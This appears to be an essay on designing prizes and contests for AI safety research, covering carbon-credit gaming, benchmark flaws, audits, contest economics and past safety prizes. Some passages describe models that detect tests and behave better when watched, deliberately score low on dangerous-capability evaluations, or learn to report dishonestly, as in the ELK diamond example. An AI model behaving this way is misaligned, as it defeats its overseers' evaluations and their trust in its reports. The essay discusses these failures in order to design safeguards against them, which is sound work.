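A factory that creates 30 kilograms of HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant, a waste rate of 3 percent, would earn 351 credits per tonne of refrigerant. At €12 a credit, which Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unchecked* (2024) gives as the average in the early years, those credits would bring in about €4,200. The refrigerant itself sold in China for as little as 8,000 yuan a tonne in 2008, or roughly €800. Cutting the waste rate to 1.1 percent would reduce the credit revenue to about €1,500. Even after China's 65 percent tax on credit revenue, the factory would have lost more by switching to the cleaner process than the refrigerant was worth.

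The regulators anticipated some of this and introduced two caps. The first limited the amount of refrigerant on which a factory could earn credits to its highest annual output between 2000 and 2004. The second limited the creditable waste rate to 3 percent or the factory's lowest annual rate in that period, whichever was lower. The caps removed the reward for exceeding those levels but gave factories no reason to go below them.

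Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) examined 163 monitoring reports. Waste rates had varied widely before the scheme, but once factories could earn credits, eleven kept their rates at or just above the cap. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its annual limit, then cut back or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

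The best evidence comes from two factories that had used up their annual allowance and could earn nothing for whole reporting periods. Both produced much less waste in those periods. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001* records that one of them, in China, averaged 1.1 percent waste for five months while making a normal amount of refrigerant. Its best annual figure before the scheme was 1.64 percent. This is close to an experiment, because the factory and most of its equipment stayed the same while the payment stopped. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) also found significantly less waste gas in periods without credits, and concluded that the scheme's rules largely determined how much refrigerant the factories made.

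Not every factory behaved this way. The CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* accepts the specific allegations but says they are "not universal behavior". Carbon Market Watch itself found three factories whose waste rates sometimes fell below the cap, which lost them credits. Factories that stopped at the production limit may have scheduled their annual maintenance for then. The panel also noticed that the rules let a factory measure the gas several times and report the most profitable reading, so some of the clustering may have come from choosing which readings to report rather than from making more gas.

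It is also unclear whether the scheme issued too many credits overall. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, compared 12 projects with estimates of what they would have emitted otherwise. In the middle scenario, factories earned credits for about 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they hadn't prevented, but also destroyed about 5,941 tonnes without credit, because the industry was growing and the caps were fixed. The result depends on how fast emissions would have grown, and other growth assumptions give anything from 8,000 tonnes too many credits to 34,000 tonnes too few. I think the caps limited excess credits overall better than critics assumed, though the factories may still have had bad incentives.

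Munnings and colleagues also point out that the regulators announced the scheme in 2003 but based the caps on output up to the end of 2004, which gave factories more than a year to inflate their baselines. Fourteen of the 19 factories had their highest output in the last baseline year, although growing demand could also explain that.

Two Russian factories earned credits without effective caps under a sister scheme called Joint Implementation. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports on a 2015 study by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss. At one factory, waste sulphur hexafluoride, another greenhouse gas, rose from 2 percent of useful output to 16.9 percent once the waste could earn credits. Schneider estimated that the factories received 28 to 33 million excess credits. Only 3 percent of the scheme's credits came from projects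 with international oversight.

The CDM's board suspended its HFC-23 rules in 2010, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011), which had asked for a creditable waste rate of 0.2 percent, low enough that no factory would gain by making extra gas. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* offered 1 percent, or a slightly higher rate such as 1.2 percent for factories that also burned the gas from production lines outside the scheme. In November 2011 the regulators cut the maximum from 3 percent to 1 percent. By then the European Union, the largest buyer, had banned the use of the credits from 2013, with a few months' grace for older ones (European Commission, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011*, 2011). Prices collapsed, and many companies threatened to release the gas, despite the profits they had already made. Governments later paid for the equipment directly and required factories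 to destroy the gas.

The closest parallel for a safety funder is paying developers to fix flaws in their own systems. A developer that earns $10,000 for each flaw it repairs has a reason to build its system carelessly.

### What goes wrong with AI safety scores

Many safety benchmarks largely measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability and found that the two rose together on many of the benchmarks. A prize for the highest score on such a benchmark would go to whoever has the biggest model, and would have almost no additionality, since companies build bigger models anyway. The funder can instead pay for how far a safety method raises a model's score above what is normal for models of the same general ability. If such models usually score 80 and the method brings one of them to 84, the funder pays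 for 4 points.

Selective reporting inflates scores without anyone falsifying a result. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the leaderboard let a few companies test many private versions and publish only the best, and that Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80 percent, and tests each on a separate random sample of 1,000 questions. Luck will typically move a score by about 1.3 points, and the best of the 20 scores will on average be 2.4 points too high, which could easily decide a close contest.

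Public tests also leak into training data. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), by Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, examined a popular test in which models fix real software bugs. Given only a description of the bug, models could name the faulty file up to 76 percent of the time, compared with at most 53 percent on projects outside the benchmark. Some of the difference is probably due to memorization. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy noted a related problem with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 25 percent, when earlier models had scored less than 2 percent, but OpenAI had run the test itself and had access to the problems. o3 may well have been much better at mathematics, but a funder couldn't safely have based a payment on that score.

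A problem peculiar to AI is that a model may detect that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were which. The best model did clearly better than chance, though a little worse than people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says models now detect tests more often. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score measures only how it behaves when tested. A prize can make this worse even when every entrant is honest, because training for a high score strengthens whatever raises it, including the ability to detect tests.

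Tests of dangerous abilities have the opposite weakness. A developer may want a *low* score on a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and scoring low is easy. One open question listed by Open Philanthropy is how easily someone could train a model to do worse on one evaluation without leaving obvious traces. Until there is a good answer, a funder shouldn't pay for low scores unless outsiders have tried hard to get high scores from the same model.

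### Defences and what they cost

Keeping the test data hidden stops entrants from training on it. Open Philanthropy asked benchmark builders to hold back a private set resembling the public one and to report the difference in scores, which shows how much of a public score is overfitting. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) goes further and awards its $700,000 according to scores on a private set of reasoning puzzles. But someone must write good new cases, keep them secret, and replace them from time to time because every score an organiser gives out reveals a little about them. Researchers also learn less from their failures when they can't see what they got wrong.

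Separate judges guard against entrants who measure their own work. HFC-23 is again an example. Estimates based on reported emissions roughly agreed with estimates from atmospheric measurements until 2014, then diverged. For 2022, atmospheric measurements implied emissions of about 13,900 tonnes, while known sources accounted for at most about 3,500, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. Nobody has fully explained the gap, but without the atmospheric measurements nobody would have known about it. An independent judge of AI systems needs access to the model and enough skill to test it properly, and few people outside the companies have both.

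A funder can require another team to replicate a result before paying for it. This catches honest mistakes as well as fraud, but it delays payment, which hurts teams without savings. Results from AI models also vary from run to run, so the funder has to say in advance how closely the replication must match the original. If a prize draws fifty entries, replicating only the top three keeps most of the benefit at a small fraction of the cost.

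Using several measures makes it harder for teams to focus on one and neglect the rest. But if the funder adds the scores together, teams will work on whichever score is easiest to raise. Requiring a minimum on each measure prevents this, though it may also reject good work. For example, an entry with a 95 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 77 percent chance of passing them all.

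Random audits let a funder check some winners thoroughly instead of checking all of them superficially, and a clawback is the right to take the money back from those who cheated. Suppose a team that would otherwise win nothing can fake a result for a cost of *k* and collect a prize of *P*. The funder audits a share *q* of winners, every audit exposes a fake, and an exposed team repays *P* and also loses *F* in deposits, reputation or future grants. Faking doesn't pay if

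*q* × (*P* + *F*) > *P* − *k*

With a prize of $1 million, a faking cost of $200,000 and no penalty beyond returning the prize, the funder would have to audit more than 80 percent of winners to deter faking. A clawback alone is a weak deterrent because a team that is caught loses only what it spent on faking. If exposure also costs the team $3 million, auditing just over 20 percent is enough. If audits expose only half of all fakes, the funder needs twice as many. A team may have spent the prize before the audit ends, so it is safer to hold back part of the money until then. Requiring large deposits would exclude able teams that already struggle to finance an attempt.

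Staged payment limits how much a funder can lose on one bad judgement. Cadenza Labs (2026) used it in a competition on detecting when AI models lie. After the organisers accepted a team's proposal, they agreed with the team on a specification for a dataset of lies, and the team received an additional $15,000 only if it delivered a dataset that met the specification. Applicants had to explain how they would verify that the examples were lies. Agreeing on a specification with each team takes time, and the organisers had to do it before they knew what was feasible. A team may also do no more than the specification requires.

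### A contest on hidden benchmarks

*The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, by AIMS, a Stanford lab that studies how to measure AI, combines several of these defences. Entrants write a program that predicts whether a given AI system will answer a given question correctly, without running the system on that question. Good predictions would let a hospital or school judge a system from a handful of tests. Entrants are competing for talks and posters at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, but a funder could offer cash prizes using the same design.

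AIMS randomly assigned whole benchmarks to a public training pool or a private test pool, because splitting the questions within each benchmark would have let a program learn a benchmark's quirks from one half and exploit them on the other. Entrants submit code instead of predictions, and the organisers' platform runs it on the private data without web search. Each trial submission is scored on a fresh sample, so a team can't repeatedly tune its program to the same questions. The final round uses the same sample for every team, so no team gains an advantage from easier questions.

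The definitions are strict too. An AI "subject" is a specific model run at a specific level of reasoning effort in a specific version of the software around it. The same model in different software counts as a different subject, which prevents arguments over what the program was supposed to predict.

The score is built on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). A perfect program gets 0, and one that always says 50 percent gets 0.25. The program makes its predictions after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 real results for each pairing of a system and a benchmark, and its final score is

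0.1*B*₀ + 0.2*B*₁ + 0.2*B*₃ + 0.2*B*₇ + 0.2*B*₁₅ + 0.1*B*₃₁

where *B*₇, for example, is the Brier score after seven results. Half of the weight is on predictions from three results or fewer. A program that needs a lot of evidence therefore does badly, as it should, since the point is to save testing. The questions whose results the program sees never count towards its score.

The organisers then rerun the method and read a technical report, whose quality affects who gets to speak. This is expensive because each run may take eight hours of computing and people have to read the reports.

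A determined team could still cheat. Teams get separate feedback on each hidden benchmark under a fixed anonymous label, so a team that submits often could slowly work out what a benchmark contains. AIMS forbids this but would have trouble detecting it. It also publishes a description of the collection from which it drew both pools, and entrants may use pretrained models, some of which were probably trained on some of the hidden questions. These risks seem acceptable to me when the prize is a conference talk, but for $1 million I would want newly written questions in the final round.

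Timetables also need more care when money is involved. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026), published in April, gave a deadline in August, but AIMS's later *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open* gives 20 November. A team that had rushed to finish by August for a large cash prize would have had good reason to complain.

Even a perfect winner would only predict answers to benchmark questions. Establishing whether those answers predict how a system behaves in a real hospital is probably harder.

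### Expert panels and fixed criteria

Fixed criteria tell entrants what they have to do and stop the organiser changing its mind afterwards. Such criteria work best when the organiser can compute the right answer and produce new test cases at will. AIcrowd's *Challenges* lists one such contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge 2026, with more than $100,000 in prizes. Entrants get the weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine what it does) and have to predict the average activity of its neurons more accurately than they could by running it many times. Organisers can find the true averages by brute force and can keep testing on new networks, so entrants have little to memorise. Before setting the contest, organisers have to make the harder judgement that this skill is worth paying for.

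Often no such criterion exists. Turing's *The Frontier AI Data Scientist Challenge* asked entrants to design and run an evaluation of an AI agent doing data science, and offered "no rigid rubric". That is sensible, because any formula for scoring the evaluations would also have to be tested. Experts are needed to notice when a clever test measures the wrong thing, or when an entry meets every condition but is useless.

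But experts often disagree about which work is good. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about 23 percent of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A panel that picks one winner from fifty good entries is probably choosing partly by chance, and entrants who understand this will put in less work.

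Entrants will also write for the judges. An entrant to an essay contest on AI risk can look up what the judges have published and agree with it. Much the same happened on Chatbot Arena, where a large number of voters act as the judges. In 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned to be chatty and likeable, and it ranked second. The version Meta released ranked far lower. If the judge is an AI model, entrants can use a similar model to score thousands of drafts and submit the one with the highest score.

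Funders can hide entrants' names and ask judges to check the main claim before they read the argument for it. They can also pay a critic to argue against each finalist's entry. I think this is the most promising remedy, because it gives someone a reason to look for flaws that good writing can hide. It roughly doubles the expert time per finalist, so it makes sense only for a short list.

The panel's discretion can also deter honest entrants. In the earlier example, a prize of $1.7 million only just justified an attempt by the able team. If that team thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the panel will wrongly reject a valid solution, its expected winnings fall to $918,000, less than the $1 million cost of an attempt, so it doesn't enter. For large prizes, I would therefore let fixed criteria pick the winner and let the panel veto only entries that meet the criteria by a trick. The panel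 would have to publish its reasons for any veto.

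## Setting the size and number of rewards

Once a funder knows what result to pay for and how to check it, it still has to decide how much to offer. The reward should be large enough that a capable team's expected gain covers its costs, but no larger than the expected social value the reward adds. If no amount meets both conditions, the money is better spent elsewhere.

### The ceiling and the floor

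Suppose a safety method would be worth *S* to everyone together, and a prize *P* raises the chance that somebody delivers it from *q*₀ to *q*₁. The funder pays only on delivery, but it also pays winners who would have done the work anyway. The prize is therefore worth offering only if

*P* < *S* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀) / *q*₁

Suppose a method is worth $10 million and has a 60 percent chance of being produced if a prize is offered. If nobody would have produced it otherwise, the ceiling on the prize is the full $10 million. If there was a 20 percent chance of getting it without the prize, the ceiling is $6.7 million, and at 50 percent it is $1.7 million. A cheaper alternative also lowers the ceiling. If $1.5 million in grants would buy the same 60 percent chance, the prize shouldn't exceed $2.5 million, however valuable the method is.

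The able team described earlier needed a prize of at least $1.67 million or so to justify a $1 million attempt with a 60 percent chance of success, assuming it had no serious rival. If a second team is just as good, and a coin toss decides the winner when both succeed, each has a 42 percent chance of winning and the floor for the prize rises to $2.4 million. In return for the extra money, the funder gets an 84 percent chance of at least one solution, up from 60 percent.

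A smaller prize can be enough when winning brings more than cash. Kalil (2006), in *Prizes for Technological Innovation*, cites the X PRIZE Foundation's report that its $10 million prize for private spaceflight drew at least $100 million of private investment, partly from people who wanted to be associated with the feat. He adds that most areas of science won't attract such backers. A tool for auditing AI models probably won't either.

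Within the bracket, offering slightly too little is usually worse than offering slightly too much. Suppose the method is worth $5 million, nobody would produce it without the prize, and the funder knows only that the able team's costs are between $0.5 million and $2 million. A prize of $1.7 million attracts the team about a third of the time, for an expected net gain of $0.7 million. A prize of $2.9 million attracts it 83 percent of the time, for an expected net gain of just over $1 million, even though the funder often overpays.

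Past prizes give little guidance on amounts. Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, discusses a $1 million prize that the Rockefeller Foundation offered in 1994 for a quick test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. Nobody claimed it, but the amount may not have been the reason, since the test had to be 99 percent accurate, cost under 25 cents, and be suitable for health workers with a primary education and at most two hours of training.

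Commercial revenues can also help set the size of a reward. Williams describes how Berndt and colleagues (2007) sized a purchase commitment for a malaria vaccine based on what recent commercial drugs had earned. These revenues are evidence of the minimum needed to interest companies, but they reveal little about the most a funder should pay, because innovators usually keep only a small part of the value they create.

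### What the whole field might be worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to set an upper limit on what a whole society should spend. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

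In Jones's model, a typical person divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending *x* on reducing the risk. AI may kill everyone at the end of a period of *T* years, with probability *δ*(*x*). The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

where *u* is the satisfaction from consumption now, *V* is the value of the rest of life, and *β* discounts the future. The risk falls with spending according to

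*δ*(*x*) = *δ*₀ × (1 − *φ* + *φ* × e^(−*αx*))

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything and *φ* is the share of it that money can remove. The effectiveness of spending, *α*, depends on how much of that removable risk a full year's GDP would eliminate. With Jones's baseline inputs, the best spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. He then changes one input at a time:

| Input | Baseline | Alternatives | Best annual spending, % of GDP |
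|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without any spending | 1% | 0.5% or 2% | 8.3 or 23.2 |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20% or 80% | 5.9 or 20.8 |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 20% or 80% | 7.2 or 12.5 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million or $15 million | 8.3 or 20.2 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 or 20 | 16.9 or 10.2 |
| Future people who count | None | As many as are alive now | 29.5 |

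More effective spending can lower the best amount, because less money is needed to reduce the risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure, but that spending should be at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

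These answers look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. In the baseline, this spending cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones puts the discounted value of a remaining life at roughly 120 years of consumption, so the cut is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP. The likely cause is that a period in the model lasts ten years, but the value of life enters as a multiple of one year's consumption.

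With both in the same units, the first dollar spent saves lives worth about 42 cents, and the model's optimal spending at a 1 percent risk is zero. Optimal spending rises to 8.3 percent of GDP at a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk. These higher risks are plausible, since the median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Very large spending can still be justified, but only with a bigger risk than Jones's baseline, more effective ways to reduce it, or some concern for future generations.

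### Why this doesn't price a paper

If lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth $100,000 per person, it is worth about $34 trillion to the United States. A paper that lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth $34 million, and one that lowers it by a billionth of a point would be worth $34,000. Nobody can tell those two papers apart, and dividing the field's value by the number of papers doesn't help, because most papers change nothing and a few may change a lot.

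Results that depend on one another make the problem worse. If a safeguard worth $10 million needs five separate results, losing any one of them destroys all of its value. Each result therefore appears to be worth $10 million, and a funder who paid each team that amount would spend $50 million.

When setting a single reward, a funder does better to start from a direct benefit of the work. For example, a monitor that saves ten companies 2,000 hours of expert review each, at $100 an hour, is worth at least $2 million. This estimate leaves out any catastrophe the monitor might prevent, but the funder can check the figures.

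### How much effort a purse buys

Once several teams compete, the size of the purse affects how hard they try as well as whether they enter. In the standard model, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a team's chance of winning equals its share of all the money that the teams spend. If a team spends *x* and its rivals together spend *R*, its expected profit from a prize *V* is

*V* × *x* / (*x* + *R*) − *x*

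The team keeps spending until another dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when

*V* × *R* / (*x* + *R*)² = 1

If *n* equal teams all reason this way, *R* is (*n* − 1) × *x*, and solving for *x* gives

*x* = *V* × (*n* − 1) / *n*²

When *n* teams compete for a prize of *V*, together they spend *V* × (*n* − 1) / *n*, and each expects a profit of *V* / *n*². With a $1 million prize, two teams spend $250,000 each, or $500,000 in total, and ten teams spend $90,000 each, or $900,000 in total. A team that knows it has no competitors spends almost nothing, which is one reason to set a minimum standard.

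The derivation assumes that the teams are equally able, know how many rivals they have, choose their spending at the same time, can afford that spending and are indifferent to risk. It also assumes that somebody always wins. Even high total spending can produce little progress. If a serious attempt costs $200,000, ten teams spending $90,000 each may produce ten half-finished attempts at the same idea.

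The model also predicts how many teams will enter. If entering costs each team a fixed sum *F* before any research starts, teams keep joining until *V* / *n*² falls to *F*. If *F* is $10,000, the $1 million prize attracts ten teams. Quadrupling the prize only doubles that number, but each team then spends about twice as much.

### One large prize or several

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between the first and second prizes in a competition, and proposed a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, studied this question for an organiser who wants to maximise total effort. In their model, contestants differ in ability, each knows only their own, and whoever makes the greatest effort wins.

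A bigger first prize makes everyone try harder, especially the most able contestants. Adding a second prize encourages contestants of middling ability, but the most able try less because they lose less by coming second. If each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last, this drop in effort always outweighs the gain from middling contestants, so the winner should get all the prize money.

Several prizes can be better if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Top contestants are then already working so hard that a slightly smaller first prize changes little, while the others can still do more quite cheaply. In one example with three contestants and costs that rise with the square of effort, the best split is about 63 to 37. (The economist Avinash Dixit offers $20 to the student who keeps clapping longest at the end of his game theory course. Moldovanu and Sela recommend several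 prizes there, having established by experiment that the pain rises steeply.)

A laboratory that can hire more staff at the going wage is closer to the first case, while three researchers working in the evenings are closer to the second. Moldovanu and Sela also suspect that several prizes are better when contestants strongly dislike risk, as small safety groups often do. But the organiser in their model wants to maximise total effort. A funder who needs only one excellent monitor has more reason to put most of the money on first place.

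### How many teams to admit

Economists have mostly advised against open entry. The contest formula shows why, if the organiser can charge an entry fee and add it to the prize. Suppose the funder has $1 million and each team has start-up costs of $100,000. With two teams, the funder can charge each $300,000 and offer a prize of $1.6 million. Each team then spends $400,000 on research and just breaks even. Because the fees take all the teams' profit, total research spending equals the $1 million minus start-up costs, which is $800,000 with two teams, $700,000 with three, and nothing with ten.

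Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, reach a similar result for teams of unequal ability, finding that two is the best number for a large class of contests. The choice of teams then matters a great deal. Fullerton and McAfee show that the usual auction formats generally don't select the best teams, although the ablest might be expected to bid most for a place, and they propose a different format. Few nonprofit safety groups could pay $300,000 to enter anyway. A funder can instead shortlist teams from short proposals, though it then has to judge their ability itself.

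Korpeoglu (2015) disputes the case against open entry, which is that more entrants discourage effort. More entrants also make a strong runner-up more likely, so winning requires better work, and this can offset the discouragement.

The best evidence on whether to limit entry comes from TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) note that Taylor (1995), Fullerton and McAfee, and Che and Gale (2003) favour limiting entry, while real organisers usually invite everyone. More entrants may discourage each other, but they also give the organiser more chances of an exceptional solution.

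In each competition, TopCoder divided several hundred programmers into rooms of up to 20, gave every room the same three problems and 75 minutes, and scored the programs automatically. Most rooms had 15 to 20 people, and sizes varied largely because some who signed up didn't appear. This let Boudreau and colleagues compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, after adjusting for the programmers' past ratings. Their data cover 645 problems and 9,661 room-problem combinations.

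Each extra rival lowered a room's average score by about 4.6 points, from a mean of 283. The best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. The type of problem made a big difference:

| Effect of one more rival | Problems from one field | Problems that combine fields |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Best score | −5.5 | +2.2 |

Problems from one field usually had a standard method. For example, 82 percent of submissions were correct for a problem that asked how many playing cards it takes to build an overhanging bridge of a given length. Problems that combined fields had no obvious approach, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened one about basketball tactics solved it. An additional entrant working on a problem of this kind might try something nobody else had thought of.

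The gain of 2.2 points is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates behind it, and the data doesn't cover contests that grow from two teams to ten, or attempts that take a year and a million dollars. Still, the pattern makes sense for safety work. A funder should probably invite a few good teams to make a known type of monitor cheaper to run, but open the contest to more entrants to find out whether a model is hiding its intentions, where nobody knows which approach will work.

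### Whether to announce progress

Some contests give the prize to whoever first reaches a fixed goal, which may be impossible. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) examines whether the organiser of such a contest should announce successes as they happen. Under the obvious design, the organiser announces them at once and gives the first winner the whole prize. Each team can then infer from the lack of an announcement that its rivals have failed too, and may conclude that the problem has no solution.

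In a numerical example of their two-round model, two teams compete for $1 million. The problem has a 50 percent chance of being solvable, and if it is, each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success. An attempt costs $90,000, and each team can make two. If both teams' first attempts fail in a public race, the chance that the problem is solvable drops to 20 percent. A second attempt would then bring in only $75,000 on average, less than it costs, so both teams quit.

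Suppose the funder instead keeps all results secret until the end and splits the prize equally among the teams that succeed. A team whose first attempt failed then doesn't know how its rival did. The chance that the rival succeeded is one in six, and if it did, the problem is solvable and half the prize is still available. A second attempt is now worth about $104,000, so a team that failed tries again, and the chance of a solution rises from 37.5 to 47 percent. Secrecy without sharing makes things worse, because the rival may already have won the whole prize, and a second attempt is worth only $62,500.

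Halac and colleagues find that this hidden, shared contest is better when the innovation is valuable enough. A safety funder should hesitate before copying it, because a fix found in the first month would stay secret until the contest ends, and teams couldn't learn from each other's failures. The design fits best when the rounds are short and the main danger is that everyone gives up too early.

### A purse in stages

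Suppose a funder wants a way to detect when a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The method would be worth $10 million. The funder thinks a contest would produce it with a probability of 80 percent, compared with 20 percent without one, so the contest adds $6 million of expected value. The funder divides a purse of $3.4 million into three stages:

| Stage | What a team must show | Awards | Able team's cost | Its chance of an award |
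|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A prototype that works on small open models | 4 × $150,000 | $100,000 | 60% |
| 2 | The same result on hidden cases, repeated by outsiders | 2 × $400,000 | $250,000 | 50% |
| 3 | Nine out of ten cases caught in an unfamiliar model, with few false alarms | 1 × $2 million | $500,000 | 40% |

We can work out whether the able team will enter by starting from the last stage. Stage 3 offers a 40 percent chance of $2 million, worth $800,000 on average, and costs $500,000, so reaching it is worth $300,000. Stage 2 offers an even chance of $700,000 (a $400,000 reward plus the $300,000 value of reaching stage 3) and costs $250,000, so reaching it is worth $100,000. Stage 1 offers a 60 percent chance of $250,000 (a $150,000 reward plus the $100,000 value of reaching stage 2). That is worth $150,000 on average and costs $100,000, so the team enters.

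A weak team with a 10 percent chance of success at stage 1 would expect to win at most $25,000 from spending the same $100,000, so it would not enter. If the funder pays out stages 1 and 2 in full and there is an 80 percent chance that a team wins the final award, the funder expects to pay $3 million, half of the value added.

A single final prize of $3.75 million would give the able team the same expected profit and cost the funder the same on average, but the team would have to spend $850,000 before receiving anything. With stage awards, it is never more than $300,000 out of pocket. In separate work on contest design, Moldovanu and Sela find that prizes for all finalists can also increase effort when each additional unit of effort costs more than the last.

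However, the funder may spend $1.4 million on the first two stages and get no final method. It should therefore make each milestone useful in itself, for example by requiring winners to publish their prototypes and failed approaches.

### When AI does the work

If AI agents cut all of the teams' costs by 90%, the funder could cut every award by 90% and leave incentives unchanged. If it keeps the awards the same, weak teams will enter too. In the Tullock model, lowering the cost of entry from $10,000 to $100 raises the number of entrants from ten to a hundred. If judging each entry takes $2,000 of experts' time, the total cost of judging rises from $20,000 to $200,000.

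Those hundred entries may contain few new ideas, because teams that give the same problem to the same AI model are likely to get similar answers. That would reduce the benefit of extra entrants, which Boudreau and colleagues attribute to independent attempts. Automatic scoring in the first round would help with the volume, and a small refundable deposit would discourage careless entries.

Even when other costs fall, computing, access to a developer's unreleased model and experiments with human subjects may cost as much as before, so a funder should ask likely entrants for a breakdown instead of applying one discount to everything. Falling costs also give teams a reason to wait. A team that could do the work for $850,000 now or $85,000 next year will start now only if it fears that a rival will win first. Short contests reduce this problem and let the funder change the prize amount for the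 next contest without breaking a promise.

Cheap labour can also lower the ceiling. If the chance that somebody solves the detection problem without the contest rises from 20 to 60 percent, and the chance with the contest stays at 80 percent, the contest adds only $2 million of expected value. The old purse, with an expected payout of $3 million, would then cost more than the value the contest adds.

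## Running a prize for safety research

Funders have run at least six contests for AI safety research since 2022. Several of these contests paid out far less than advertised, and one ran out of money before choosing a winner.

### Prizes that nobody won

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems trustworthy, held a contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training a model to report honestly what it knows. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system may have registered the theft, but if its trainers rewarded answers that matched what they saw on the video, it may have learned to say that the diamond is safe.

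Entrants proposed training methods, and ARC's researchers looked for a counterexample to each, meaning a plausible way that a model trained by that method could still end up dishonest. A proposal could win money without solving the problem if it overcame the counterexamples ARC already knew. ARC offered up to $50,000 for a single proposal. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

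The contest didn't solve ELK, and ARC's researchers went on to develop a different mathematical approach. The contest may have been more useful for finding researchers. Sam Marks, who won the largest prize in the first round, later became a safety researcher at Anthropic, and Jacob Hilton, another winner, later led ARC. Both might have ended up in the field anyway.

The Inverse Scaling Prize (2022–23) offered $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000, for tasks that larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks would be a warning, since companies keep building larger models. In one winning task, models had to end a famous saying with an unexpected word. Larger models had memorised more sayings, so they gave the usual ending more often. The organisers ran each task on models of several sizes to measure the trend, and reviewers judged whether the trend mattered. Eleven tasks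 won third prizes of $5,000 each. No entry met the standard for a second prize or the grand prize, so the organisers awarded only $55,000.

Google researchers soon tried the eleven tasks on models trained with five times as much computing power. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four of them. On six, it got worse and then recovered. The original findings were still informative, but a funder who had paid $100,000 for one of those six trends might have regretted it. A prize for a trend could pay half immediately and the other half if the trend holds in the next generation of models.

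AI Alignment Awards, another contest announced in 2022, advertised prizes of up to $100,000, with most expected to be between $1,000 and $20,000. It received 118 submissions and awarded seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, plus five honourable mentions of $1,000.

A fixed standard saves the funder from paying for weak work, but people who have watched a few of these contests will doubt that the full advertised amount will be paid. An organiser can instead promise to pay the best entries whatever their quality, at the risk of rewarding mediocre ones. It could also combine the two by guaranteeing small prizes for the best entries and reserving a large one for an entry that meets the standard.

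### Who can enter, and who does

The rules have to establish who is ineligible before anyone starts work. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center, which ran the contest, would have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he sat on its board. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran a contest with the company Scale AI on fairly typical terms. The terms exclude the organisers' employees and current contractors, make the judges' decisions final, and leave winners to pay any tax and check that they can legally accept the money.

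The organizer also has to state in the rules what each kind of winner gets. In October 2026 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun began naming the winners of a prize for solving mathematical problems with AI. According to Protos' *Winners of the Justin Sun Prize named… but still no prize*, three people had solved six problems, but it wasn't clear what they would receive. The advertised $1 million applied to only seven of more than 1,000 listed problems, and a committee whose members Sun hadn't named would set the amounts for the rest.

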